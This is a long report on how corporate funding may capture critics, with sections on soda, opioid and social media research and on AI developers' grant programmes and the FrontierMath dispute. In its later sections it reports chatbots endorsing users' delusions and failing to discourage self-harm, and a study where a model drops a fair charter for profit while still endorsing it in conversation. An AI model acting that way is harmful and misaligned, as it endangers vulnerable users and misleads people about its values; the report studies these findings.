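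When an agency issues a final rule, it publishes a discussion of the arguments it received. The third finding is that this discussion was more similar to a company's comment, by 16% of a standard deviation, when a nonprofit with a recent grant from that company had also commented. In these cases, agencies that usually name commenters mentioned the company 33% more often and were more than twice as likely to mention it at all. The results barely changed after adjusting for the company's spending on lobbying the agency. The economists measured regulators' attention to the company and did not test whether the legal text of the rule changed.

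### Comments for sale or comments made possible

Bertrand and colleagues offer two possible explanations for these patterns. In the first, "comments-for-sale", nonprofits change what they tell regulators in return for money. In the second, "comments facilitation", the company pays some of the costs of groups that already agree with it, so they can afford to comment.

The 76% increase could have come from grants buying comments that groups would not otherwise have written, or from grants paying for staff to write comments the groups already wanted to submit. The regulators' response doesn't show which happened, because an agency that is unaware of the grant sees the same comment in both cases.

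The similarity results bear more directly on the question. The facilitation reading can explain them only if companies time their gifts to moments of agreement, and Bertrand and colleagues doubt that companies could target grants so precisely, especially within a narrow set of issues. Their doubt is reasonable, but a weakly significant shift of 6% of a standard deviation is weak evidence. The statistics show that grants and joint comments tend to occur around the same time, but not how often anyone changed their mind.

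Individual cases can show a reversal more clearly. In Cleveland, the leader of the Greater Abyssinia Baptist Church voiced concerns about a pricing plan by the power company FirstEnergy, and members of his congregation marched against it. In 2016, the company's foundation gave the church $100,000. The same year, the church's leader was the first to sign a letter from local clergy asking the state's governor to support the plan. The foundation donated again in 2017. This is close to a pure case of opposition capture, because a critic became a supporter, although FirstEnergy may have persuaded him on the merits.

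This kind of support can harm the nonprofit. GLAAD, an American gay rights organisation, endorsed AT&T's attempt to take over T-Mobile without telling the regulator that AT&T had funded it. After the press reported the connection, GLAAD's president and six board members resigned.

Research and policy nonprofits in the study commented more often than others, but a grant seemed to have less effect on whether they commented. The result is marginal at best, but it is encouraging for AI watchdogs because these are the nonprofits in the study that most resemble AI safety groups. They may be harder to influence than a church or a youth club.

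### Industry sponsorship of medical research

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether funders affect research. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Cochrane, an organisation known for careful summaries of medical evidence, published the review. The review reports risk ratios, where 1 means no difference and 1.34 means an outcome was 34% more common in sponsored studies.

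| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 in every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that 67 in every 100 sponsored studies did. The result on harms is too imprecise to show a difference in either direction.

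Standard quality checks did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were about as good as others on most of the usual measures and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Companies could still skew the evidence from sound trials by comparing their drug with a weak rival or by leaving disappointing results unpublished. The gap could also have an innocent cause, since companies will pay to test the drugs they expect to work. But skill at picking good drugs would not explain the fourth row of the table, which shows that sponsored studies more often reached conclusions that their own results didn't support.

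A sponsor can therefore influence AI research even when the methods are competent. A developer could fund excellent studies of how chatbots help students while nobody funds a study of how chatbots mislead them. Each published paper might be accurate, but the literature as a whole would still make the product look better than it is. Reviewers should check both whether a paper's conclusions go beyond its data and which questions the funder chose not to fund.

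### Soda companies and public health groups

Soda makers have funded many organisations that might have campaigned against them. Bertrand and colleagues cite a count of 95 national public health organisations that took money from Coca-Cola or PepsiCo between 2011 and 2015. The researchers who made the count did not examine whether the groups' positions changed.

There is evidence that some groups' criticism changed around the time of a corporate gift. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million, with no formal conditions, to the American professional association for children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the scientific evidence as "unclear". Save the Children stopped campaigning for soda taxes after a grant, whereas the dentists' association continued to discuss soft drinks but weakened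 its claims.

Coca-Cola was more directly involved with the Global Energy Balance Network, an anti-obesity group run by a University of Colorado professor. The company gave it $1.5 million, suggested material for its website, advised on who should lead it and edited its mission statement. The group emphasised lack of exercise as a cause of obesity. It closed after the press published emails revealing Coca-Cola's role. This looks more like creating an ally than silencing a critic, since the company helped shape the group's purpose.

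When New York City tried to ban large sugary drinks, two civil rights groups that had received money from soda companies, the local NAACP and the Hispanic Federation, filed a brief arguing that the ban would unfairly hurt ethnic minorities. The judge cited their arguments when he struck down the ban. Both groups may well have believed what they wrote, since many small shops and their customers did stand to lose. But the soda companies benefited because the objection came from organisations with no obvious stake in selling drinks.

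### Opioid makers and patient groups

*Fueling an Epidemic*, a February 2018 report by the staff of the American senator Claire McCaskill, found that five opioid makers gave nearly $9 million from 2012 to 2017 to 14 professional societies and groups that spoke for people in pain. Several recipients played down the risk of addiction, lobbied against limits on prescribing or attacked a guideline, which the federal government still issued in 2016, advising doctors to be more cautious with opioids for chronic pain.

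The selection effect is a serious possibility here, because people with chronic pain had their own reasons to fear losing their medicine, and companies naturally preferred to fund groups that shared this fear. But patient groups had a duty to warn their members about addiction, and a group that relied on opioid makers had a financial reason to neglect that duty.

One of them, the American Pain Foundation, received about 90% of its $5 million income in 2010 from drug and device companies, according to a 2011 report by ProPublica, an investigative newsroom. The foundation closed in May 2012, as a Senate committee began investigating its ties to opioid makers. A group this dependent on its funders may lose most of its staff as well as a project if it criticizes them. Its members also lose their advocate if the funding becomes a scandal.

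### What carries over to AI

The feeling of obligation in the Munich experiment was not tied to any particular industry, so there is little reason to think AI researchers are immune to it. In-kind support may also create this feeling, because a laboratory that receives free computing credits has still received a favour.

The rulemaking statistics are harder to apply to AI. Bertrand and colleagues had about 122 million pair-years to search for a rare event, whereas AI has a handful of large developers and perhaps a few hundred groups that scrutinise them. A similar study of AI could easily miss an effect of the same size. Like theirs, it would also miss many gifts, because it could not trace money that companies gave directly or that executives gave personally. That would exclude Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which does not have to publish tax filings, and much of the giving by the company's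 staff.

AI donors' interests are also less uniform. A soda company opposes soda taxes, so a grantee that moves closer to the company's position has become less critical of the industry. Some AI developers and their staff support stricter regulation, at least in public. A group could move closer to such a donor's position by demanding tougher laws, so similarity to the donor would be a poor measure of capture. Researchers would do better to look at what the group says about the donor's own models and conduct.

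The largest gap in these studies is that they mostly measure added support and seldom measure lost criticism. The decision-maker in the Munich games had to choose a product and could not stay silent. Bertrand and colleagues counted comments, so in their main results a critic who gave up looks the same as a group that was never interested. Their indirect test for hush money found no sign of it, but it could not identify particular critics who had dropped a subject. The Cochrane review could not include studies that nobody carried out. Research on social media companies is a closer parallel to AI, since those companies control data that their critics need. To measure lost criticism in AI, a researcher would have to start with groups that criticised a developer before it funded them, then count what they published about that developer afterwards.

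## Technology companies' ties to the academics who study them

Social media companies fund many of the academics who study them and hold most of the data those academics need. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) counted such ties in 295 articles by 1,210 authors. The articles came from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four of their sister journals, and 745 policy documents have cited them.

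The researchers looked for years in which each author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them or collaborated with their staff. They used OpenAlex, an open database of academic publications, and the companies' award announcements, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand. A paper had a "disclosable tie" if at least one author had such a link within the journal's period for competing interests, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

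| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee among the authors | 8% |
| Papers that declare a competing interest | 13% |
| Papers with a tie that readers could identify from the paper itself | 20% |
| Papers with a disclosable tie | 49% |
| Papers declaring no competing interests that had a disclosable tie | 42% of 227 |
| Papers whose academic editor had a disclosable tie | 35% of 167 |
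| Named peer reviewers with a disclosable tie | 30% of 82 |

The gap between 20% and 49% is the firmest result because it doesn't depend on whether the ties changed the findings. The most common tie was collaboration, which some researchers may not consider a conflict of interest. But authors seem to have left funding undisclosed about as often as collaboration.

Only 21% of the researchers had ties, but 49% of the papers did, because a paper counts if even one of its authors has a tie. If one researcher in five has a tie and teams of three form at random, about half the teams will include someone with a tie.

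Long-term support went to a much smaller group. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up each author's years of funding or collaboration, counting each company separately. The top 10% of authors had 79% of the total, and one had 33 company-years. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie. The study can't establish whether companies seek out prominent researchers or whether the companies' data and money help researchers become prominent.

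Some of these researchers also edit or review other people's papers. None of the editors' ties appeared in the published papers. Editors with ties sometimes handled papers by their own recent co-authors, which no independent editor in the sample did. By the study's estimate, about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This estimate is less reliable than the others because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named. It also counts a reviewer's single four-year-old grant the same as an author's employment at a company.

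But the search missed a lot. Public records showed only 14% of the years in which editors' CVs listed company funding. Outsiders can't check how the study classified particular people, because the team withheld its data to protect their identities. The team also declared that a University of Washington centre to which two of its members belong has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

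### A tilt in the topics

Companies may care more about what academics study than about how many they support. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five subjects by their shared references. In three (mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis), ties were about as common as in the whole sample. Ties were more common than expected in research on the sharing of misinformation, which often tests why people pass on false headlines, and rare in research on platform dynamics, the subject most likely to reveal harm from the platforms' design.

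This pattern suits the companies. If careless users are the main cause of misinformation, the obvious remedy is to warn or educate them, whereas a faulty ranking algorithm might call for regulating the product. But the researchers do not show that funding caused the tilt. Companies may have drawn academics towards studying users, or academics who already studied users may have been more likely to form ties. Ties were also no rarer among the mental health papers, although harm to teenagers is a damaging subject for Meta. This counts somewhat against deliberate steering. Because the study compared only broad subjects, it could not show whether academics with ties reached gentler conclusions within them.

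### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), first circulated in 2020, brought the comparison with tobacco companies into AI ethics. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry effort to recruit scientists who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. American tobacco companies also ran a research council that had spent more than $130 million on outside scientists by 1986. Most of the money funded research unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the lawyers who controlled the money rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. The companies could still show juries a list of the universities they had supported.

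Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding academia can help technology companies improve their image, influence universities, shape research questions and find sympathetic academics. To measure the opportunity for influence, they checked the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards ever received from any of 14 large technology companies.

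| Professors | Number | Funding history known | Funded by a large technology company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 (52% of those known) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 83 | 48 (58%) |
| With at least one AI ethics paper since 2015 | 49 | 33 | 19 (58%) |

The percentages exclude professors who published too little about their funding. Depending on how many of them had company money, the true share among the ethics researchers could be from 39% to 71%. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted doctoral funding and any past job with the companies, including internships, the share rose to 32 of the 33 researchers with known histories.

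At these universities, the companies had funded AI ethics researchers no more often than other AI researchers. That looks more like heavy spending on AI in general than a campaign aimed at critics.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge several weaknesses in the analogy between tobacco and technology companies. They do not claim that the influence is intentional, because lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' private motives but no comparable documents exist for technology companies. Most people also think technology has done more good than harm, and it is much easier to link a death to smoking than to show that a recommendation algorithm damaged democracy. The four universities they studied are among the richest and best connected, and other departments may have fewer ties to industry.

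"The Grey Hoodie Project" compares technology companies' funding of academia with the tobacco industry's, partly because tobacco provokes a "negative gut reaction". Early readers had insisted that peer review would catch any bias, but they took conflicts of interest more seriously after the comparison. The comparison may be persuasive, but disgust at tobacco companies is not evidence about other industries. Medicine is a fairer precedent, since sponsors there seem to influence research on products that are often useful.

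*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares demands for strong evidence before regulating AI with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. It found that five of the 17 authors of one article making such a demand had company affiliations that the article did not disclose, including a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI businesses. The article should have disclosed these affiliations. But the other 12 authors signed the same argument and had no such undisclosed affiliation, so the ties don't explain the article's position well.

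### When the company holds the data

Companies' control of data may limit criticism more than their funding does, because public funders can in principle replace a company's grant but can't supply its data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares social media researchers to climate scientists in a world where only oil companies could see how fossil fuels affect the climate.

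Companies have made it harder for researchers to get data. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, and X ended affordable access for academics. X told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month. Researchers can also "scrape" public pages with automated tools, but those who still have official access may avoid publishing scraped results for fear of losing it, which would be self-censorship even without a grant.

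Companies can also limit what a study could find by restricting the data they share. Under a project run by Meta and the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, four teams will receive data about teenagers' use of a Meta platform but may not ask for the specific posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others. The outside teams could do careful, honest work and still be unable to detect this kind of harm.

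A larger collaboration examined Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Two academics with existing ties to Meta led it, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the election, but the journals' editors and reviewers did not know about them when they judged the papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while somebody measures its pollution.

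Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access to their data, because it can reveal people's private lives. Facebook tightened its rules after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused its users' information. Joint projects also let academics run experiments that no outsider could. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept this. They would rather have the law require access and independent boards decide who receives it than separate companies and universities completely.

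When a company gives only some researchers access to its data, that access is a form of in-kind support, and a researcher who wants to keep it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Refusing data to a critic, by contrast, is not opposition capture as defined here, because the company has given the critic nothing.

Much AI research also depends on companies. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, examined 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language technology. Of the 50 papers whose authors were all academics or government researchers, 43 used at least one model that someone else had trained, and companies had made nearly all such models. Aitken and colleagues say this reliance does not prove capture. How researchers obtain a model also matters, because a company can close a critic's account for an online service but can't easily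 take back a model that anyone may download.

### Sponsors at a conference on AI's harms

The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a leading venue for research on the harms of algorithms. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue that companies have captured the conference. Their main example is a 2021 paper on Pymetrics, a firm whose software screens job applicants. Pymetrics paid for the study and set its scope, and four of the eight authors worked there, including the chief executive. The paper tested whether the software met a US guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software passed, and Pymetrics advertised it as "independently audited".

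The paper disclosed these arrangements and stated that Pymetrics had not altered the audit's methods or results. Young and colleagues doubt that the paper would have been published if the software had failed the audit. Their suspicion is plausible but unproven. Their case study shows how a company can use a conference's reputation, but a single case can't show how often this happens or whether FAccT has become less critical.

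Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) report in the conference's own *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* that companies provided 71% of its $365,000 in sponsorship in 2022. Eighteen of the 72 members of the conference's steering committee had ties to companies that often sponsor such events, seven of them to Microsoft. Barocas, who worked at Microsoft, declares a conflict of interest in the review.

Even so, the committee voted that year to reject Google and Meta as sponsors. The rejection was only partial, because the committee accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google. But a committee controlled by its sponsors would be unlikely to have rejected two of the largest.

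Barocas and Hildebrandt also report that sponsorship covered nearly half of the conference's costs. Without it, registration fees would have fallen almost $200,000 short of paying for the essentials. Sponsorship also helps pay for travel grants and keeps fees down for students and civil society groups, who include many of the companies' likely critics. If FAccT relied on foundations instead, it might take money from those same groups. Some participants still see a drawback. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer et al., 2022), a survey of 60 people involved in the conference, quotes one who thought some questions were difficult to ask in research within companies.

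### Digital rights groups and court settlements

Groups that campaign for privacy and free expression online also receive money from the companies they watch. Goldenfein and Mann traced these payments in *Tech money in civil society* (2022) and found that some groups had long-term financial relationships with large technology companies. The relationships are hard to interpret because part of the money comes through the courts.

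When a company settles a privacy lawsuit brought on behalf of millions of users, each person's share may be too small to be worth sending. A court can instead approve a *cy pres* award, a payment to charities whose work should benefit those users. One of Facebook's settlements created the Digital Trust Foundation, which gave $200,000 to the Center for Democracy and Technology and $100,000 each to the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

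These awards can be far larger than ordinary gifts. Fortune's *Google and Facebook's new tactic in the tech wars* (2012) reported that EFF stood to receive about 12% of $16.1 million from two settlements, one with Google and one with Facebook, although the court had not yet approved Facebook's. EFF's share would be roughly $1.9 million, compared with about $25,000 from a direct Google gift.

Funding alone did not determine EFF's positions. It had criticised both companies over privacy and supported laws they opposed, though it had never sued either of them. It often sided with them in copyright disputes, opposing liability for platforms over pirated material that users uploaded. A group devoted to free expression online could easily reach that view without any payment.

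Goldenfein and Mann think the money probably has a subtler influence. They suggest it encourages groups to favour remedies that play down the conflict between platforms and their users, such as giving individuals more control over their data. But in their introduction, which barnoldlaw's *Cooption* (2022) quotes, they concede that they cannot directly show a link between the funding and the groups' political aims.

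Settlement money is a poor measure of a company's generosity, since a lawsuit forces the company to pay and a judge must approve the recipients. Companies may still influence the list of charities the two sides propose. EPIC objected to the list in a case over Google's social network Buzz and persuaded the court to give it a share of the money, according to Stanford CIS (2012). Such a payment is weak evidence of capture because the settling parties did not choose the critic who received it.

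A group that hopes for these awards gains when people sue technology companies, which should make it less friendly to those companies. But it also gains when settlements pay charities, even if users would have preferred cash or a change in the company's behaviour. Piedmont Exedra reported that an objector to one Google settlement said Google already gave to some of the proposed recipients, so it could count gifts it would have made anyway as part of its punishment.

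### What a count of ties can prove

Counting ties can show how common they are, who has them and whether people disclose them, but not that they reduced criticism, because very different histories can produce almost the same count. Suppose 50 researchers study the design of platforms and 50 study the behaviour of users. If a company funds 20 of those who study users, 40% of that group will have ties and none of the design group will. If it instead funds ten from each group, and the ten who studied design switch to studying users, the user group will have 60 members, a third of them with ties, and again no one in the design group will have ties.

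The money changed what anyone studied only in the second case. A researcher could tell the two cases apart using dated publication records, but not from a single count of ties by subject. Even in the first case, funding could change the field over time if the funded researchers publish more and train more students, a process that philosophers of science call industrial selection.

Ties can also become so common that their effect is hard to measure. In the Grey Hoodie sample, all but one of the 33 AI ethics researchers with known histories had a tie to a large technology company, which left only one researcher without ties for comparison.

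## Research grants, free tools and model access from AI developers

Researchers funded by the same company can differ widely in how freely they can criticise it, depending largely on who chose them, who owns their results and whether they will need its support again next year. AI developers publish some of these terms, so outsiders can compare critics' complaints with the rules and, in a few cases, with the research that followed.

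### OpenAI's mental health grants

On 1 December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health, giving applicants 18 days to apply. At the time, it faced lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had deepened users' delusions and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI (2025) set the grants at $5,000 to $100,000 each and said that the company, rather than the OpenAI Foundation, would pay.

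In *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), OpenAI said that a panel of "internal researchers and experts" would choose the projects. It wanted results that could inform its own safety work and the wider field, and its expected outputs included research papers and datasets. The published terms don't require recipients to get OpenAI's approval before publishing, but they don't rule out such a requirement, so a recipient's freedom to publish depends on the grant agreement.

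OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications. Its budget would cover 20 projects at the maximum grant size, and only 100 even at $20,000 each. The company has said it is looking for ways to expand the programme, so rejected applicants who hope to reapply have the same reason as grant recipients to soften their criticism. Others may resent being rejected, as some of the students in the Munich experiment seemed to.

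Most of the topics OpenAI suggested concern how chatbots should respond to people, such as those who are grieving or who describe their distress in slang. None is about how often chatbots make users' mental health worse. The list encouraged applicants to study the suggested topics, but they could propose others.

### The grantwashing argument

Critics use "grantwashing" to describe small research grants that improve a company's image while the company withholds the data researchers need to answer their questions. Matias and Epps, academics who study technology's effects on people, applied the term to OpenAI's mental health grant programme in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (2025), before OpenAI had chosen any recipients.

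They begin with the timing of the announcement, which came a week after OpenAI's lawyers denied in court that the company was to blame for the suicide of a California teenager who had used ChatGPT. Companies tend to give more after bad publicity, but a company in that position also has good reason to want a safer product. The timing fits both motives, and opposition capture doesn't depend on motive.

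Their complaint about the size of the grants is stronger. The median research grant from America's National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024, more than six times OpenAI's maximum of $100,000. Matias and Epps say that good research on mental health harms needs large samples, access to patients and support for participants at risk. OpenAI's maximum grant would cover little of this. They conclude that underfunded studies "inevitably produce inconclusive results", which other scientists then have to resolve while the company benefits from the doubt.

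At least one study that acknowledges support from the programme doesn't fit this prediction. *DelusionEval* (2026), by Moore, Mock and colleagues, gave a range of models 589 conversation histories from 18 users who had experienced delusions and scored the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. Every family of models showed these behaviours at substantial rates. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of delusional replies was 32% for GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% for GPT-4o and 16% for GPT-5.4. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before a conversation, models failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time, up from 30%.

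The results are clear, and some are unflattering to OpenAI. However, an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, judged all the replies and might miss the same problems that related models miss. The study also had 12 authors, so a grant of at most $100,000 may have covered only part of its cost. Still, the results show that "inevitably" was too strong.

*DelusionEval* also gives some support to the complaint about data. Matias and Epps argue that OpenAI is withholding the data that would help most, its records of how people use its products. Moore and colleagues instead collected transcripts from 18 users who reported harm. These transcripts can show how a chatbot behaves once a conversation has gone wrong, but not what share of users this happens to. OpenAI could estimate that from its logs. European regulators were still deciding in December 2025 whether the company would have to give researchers access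 to data.

Finally, Matias and Epps argue that company funding can reduce trust in scientists. In their own research, they found that grieving families who blame technology companies refuse to talk to scientists who take those companies' money. They add that lawyers and politicians can use a grant to discredit a scientist who later testifies, "for as little as $5,000 a scientist". This would be opposition capture even if the scientist's opinions never changed, because the grant would make her less able to oppose the company.

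Some funded researchers have nonetheless been able to study people harmed by chatbots. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, and two of its authors declare OpenAI funding for other mental health research. The reports came through a survey by the Human Line Project, whose chief executive is also an author. People may have answered because they trusted that group, and they may not have known about the funding. The study therefore does not establish that victims would knowingly take part in research by people OpenAI funds, but it is better evidence that the funding did not stop these two researchers from publishing on the harms of chatbots.

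Matias and Epps also say that grantwashing makes policymakers back away from regulation and that the method "works every time". Their main precedent is Meta, which in 2019 announced grants of $50,000 to six scientists studying Instagram and well-being. According to a court ruling they quote, Meta's leaders were at the same time pressing internal researchers to change their work to limit the company's liability. This evidence is damning about Meta, but it doesn't show that the grants delayed any law.

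One proposal is that AI companies give 3% to 5% of their annual research budgets to independent safety science, as the Human Genome Project did for research on its ethical and social effects. A fixed percentage would deal with the size of the grants, and with their timing if it applied every year, but researchers would still lack usage data.

### Grants on teenagers and on economic policy

OpenAI addressed some of these complaints in a $5 million programme on teenagers that it announced in September 2026. Its call for proposals, *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), allows up to $1 million per project, well above the institute's median grant. Applicants must disclose their financial ties to industry. One of the ten criteria is whether a project can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable" to AI companies.

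That criterion is an improvement, but OpenAI's "internal experts and advisors" still decide which proposals meet it. They may also prefer research on ChatGPT, and they also judge proposals on how well they complement OpenAI's internal research. A preference for ChatGPT could expose the company to more criticism, since the studies would be about its own product. But the call doesn't offer researchers any usage data.

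OpenAI requires every recipient to submit a final report, and an update in early 2027 that includes early findings where appropriate. It encourages recipients to publish but does not require it. Early findings could help the company fix a dangerous feature sooner. But a researcher who has awkward results and hopes for another grant could report them only to OpenAI and still meet every obligation. Requiring publication would prevent this.

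The 2026 policy grants are smaller and narrower. OpenAI published proposals for sharing the benefits of AI in April and invited organisations to study them in May. *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) required applicants to name the proposal they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". More than 400 people and organisations applied. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced 14 winners, who share $1 million in cash (about $71,000 each on average) and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models.

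The winners do not look like a group of allies. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) describes the American recipients, who include the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute, as coming from across the political spectrum. Another winner, the Institute for Security and Technology, will work out how to detect AI systems that are improving themselves out of control and when companies and governments should step in, which could lead to limits on OpenAI.

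The influence is more likely to come through the choice of subject. A think tank that accepts the terms spends six months on ideas that OpenAI put forward, even if it rejects them. Two of the projects will examine a "Right to AI", which could bring OpenAI many new customers if governments adopted it. Another will study how American states can expand their electricity supply for data centres. None of the 14 project summaries mentions examining OpenAI's own conduct. Most of these organisations might never have attempted that, so the grants may not have displaced any such work. The results are due in 2027.

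### Pooled funds for alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. AI developers give some of their money for it through shared funds, which can make the link between a company and the researchers it pays for less direct.

That distance can shrink, as it did at the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, set up the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. OpenAI's nonprofit gave it another $1 million in 2024, according to Observer. In *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the Forum said that the Meridian Institute, a separate organization, would administer the money with advice from independent experts. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took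 over the fund.

In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million, including two evaluators, Apollo Research and SecureBio. The fund had invited proposals in late 2024, when Meridian still ran it. The Forum says the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent problems. An evaluator that wants some of that money now has to apply to an association of the companies whose models it tests.

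The fund has supported useful work, including SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the test addresses whether AI models could help malicious people do dangerous virology. A high score is bad publicity for a developer, but the companies also need the information, so they had their own reasons to pay for the test.

The Alignment Project is better insulated from its funders because a public body runs it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from backers that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, with OpenAI giving £5.6 million, about a fifth of the new £27 million total.

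| Programme | Money | Applications | Projects funded | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mental health | Up to $2 million | More than 1,000 | At least 20 if OpenAI spends it all | OpenAI's panel |
| OpenAI, teenagers | $5 million | Closed October 2026 | At least 5 if OpenAI spends it all | OpenAI's experts and advisers |
| OpenAI, economic policy | $1 million and up to $1 million in credits | More than 400 | 14 | OpenAI |
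| AI Safety Fund, December 2025 group | More than $5 million | More than 100 | 11 | The fund, now under the Frontier Model Forum |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | More than 800 | 60 | UK AI Security Institute and a review panel, with possible input from funders |

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says its contribution does not influence the selection process and only pays for more projects that reviewers have already approved. This is plausible, since the UK AI Security Institute had planned to make its decisions the previous November. The institute's general rules are looser: *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* provides for an independent panel but also says that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and *How to apply* adds that other funders may set their own conditions for the grants. A developer that joined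 at the start could therefore have had more say over which projects were selected than OpenAI describes.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, the project's expert advisers include Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee's job is to oversee OpenAI's safety practices, so Kolter does not simply represent the company. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the project's grants.

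The funded research has begun to appear, including *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which received money from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. The paper examines a prominent method in which developers train a model on documents about good behaviour before teaching it specific tasks, hoping that the values will carry over to new situations. The researchers had models choose ships for trading runs, and used the documents to teach some of them to follow a charter of fair rules even when it cost more.

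The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. A model that had read about the charter before this training followed it 90% of the time when fairness and profit conflicted. When 2% of the examples favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. Baines and colleagues conclude that there is too little public evidence to rely on the method for powerful AI. They also call for more openness about research, since companies may use better versions that outsiders can't see.

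Developer-linked money thus paid for a sceptical result about a method that matters to developers. But the criticism was of a technique, and a company loses little by learning that a technique is weak. Accusing a particular company of releasing an unsafe model would take more independence.

The barrier a public body provides also lasts only as long as its programme. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute promised another round that summer. Its page on *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

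### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed that it scored about 25% on the test. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, which was the first public mention of OpenAI's funding.

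In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on the FrontierMath test complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many contributors had not known about the funding. They had signed secrecy agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email, supposedly to keep the questions away from AI companies, but OpenAI had most of the questions and answers all along. Fortune (2025) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the public presentation of OpenAI's o3 model "manipulative and disgraceful".

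Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had stopped Epoch from revealing who was paying and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Several readers pointed out that the company could gain an advantage without breaking this promise, by testing many experimental models on the problems and keeping whatever raised the score.

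Epoch gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all, but Epoch would keep the solutions to 50 of them to itself so that it could check any company's results independently. Epoch also said that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it had told some of them without naming OpenAI. OpenAI therefore imposed part of the secrecy, but Epoch was at fault for not telling every contributor that an AI company was involved.

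Epoch kept the right to test any model and publish the results, so the contract did not silence it as an evaluator. But the secrecy harmed mathematicians, who could not refuse to work for OpenAI if they did not know they were doing so, and readers, who could not take the sponsor's access into account when judging o3's score. One commenter on the forum objected only to the concealment, not to Epoch taking the money or OpenAI having the solutions.

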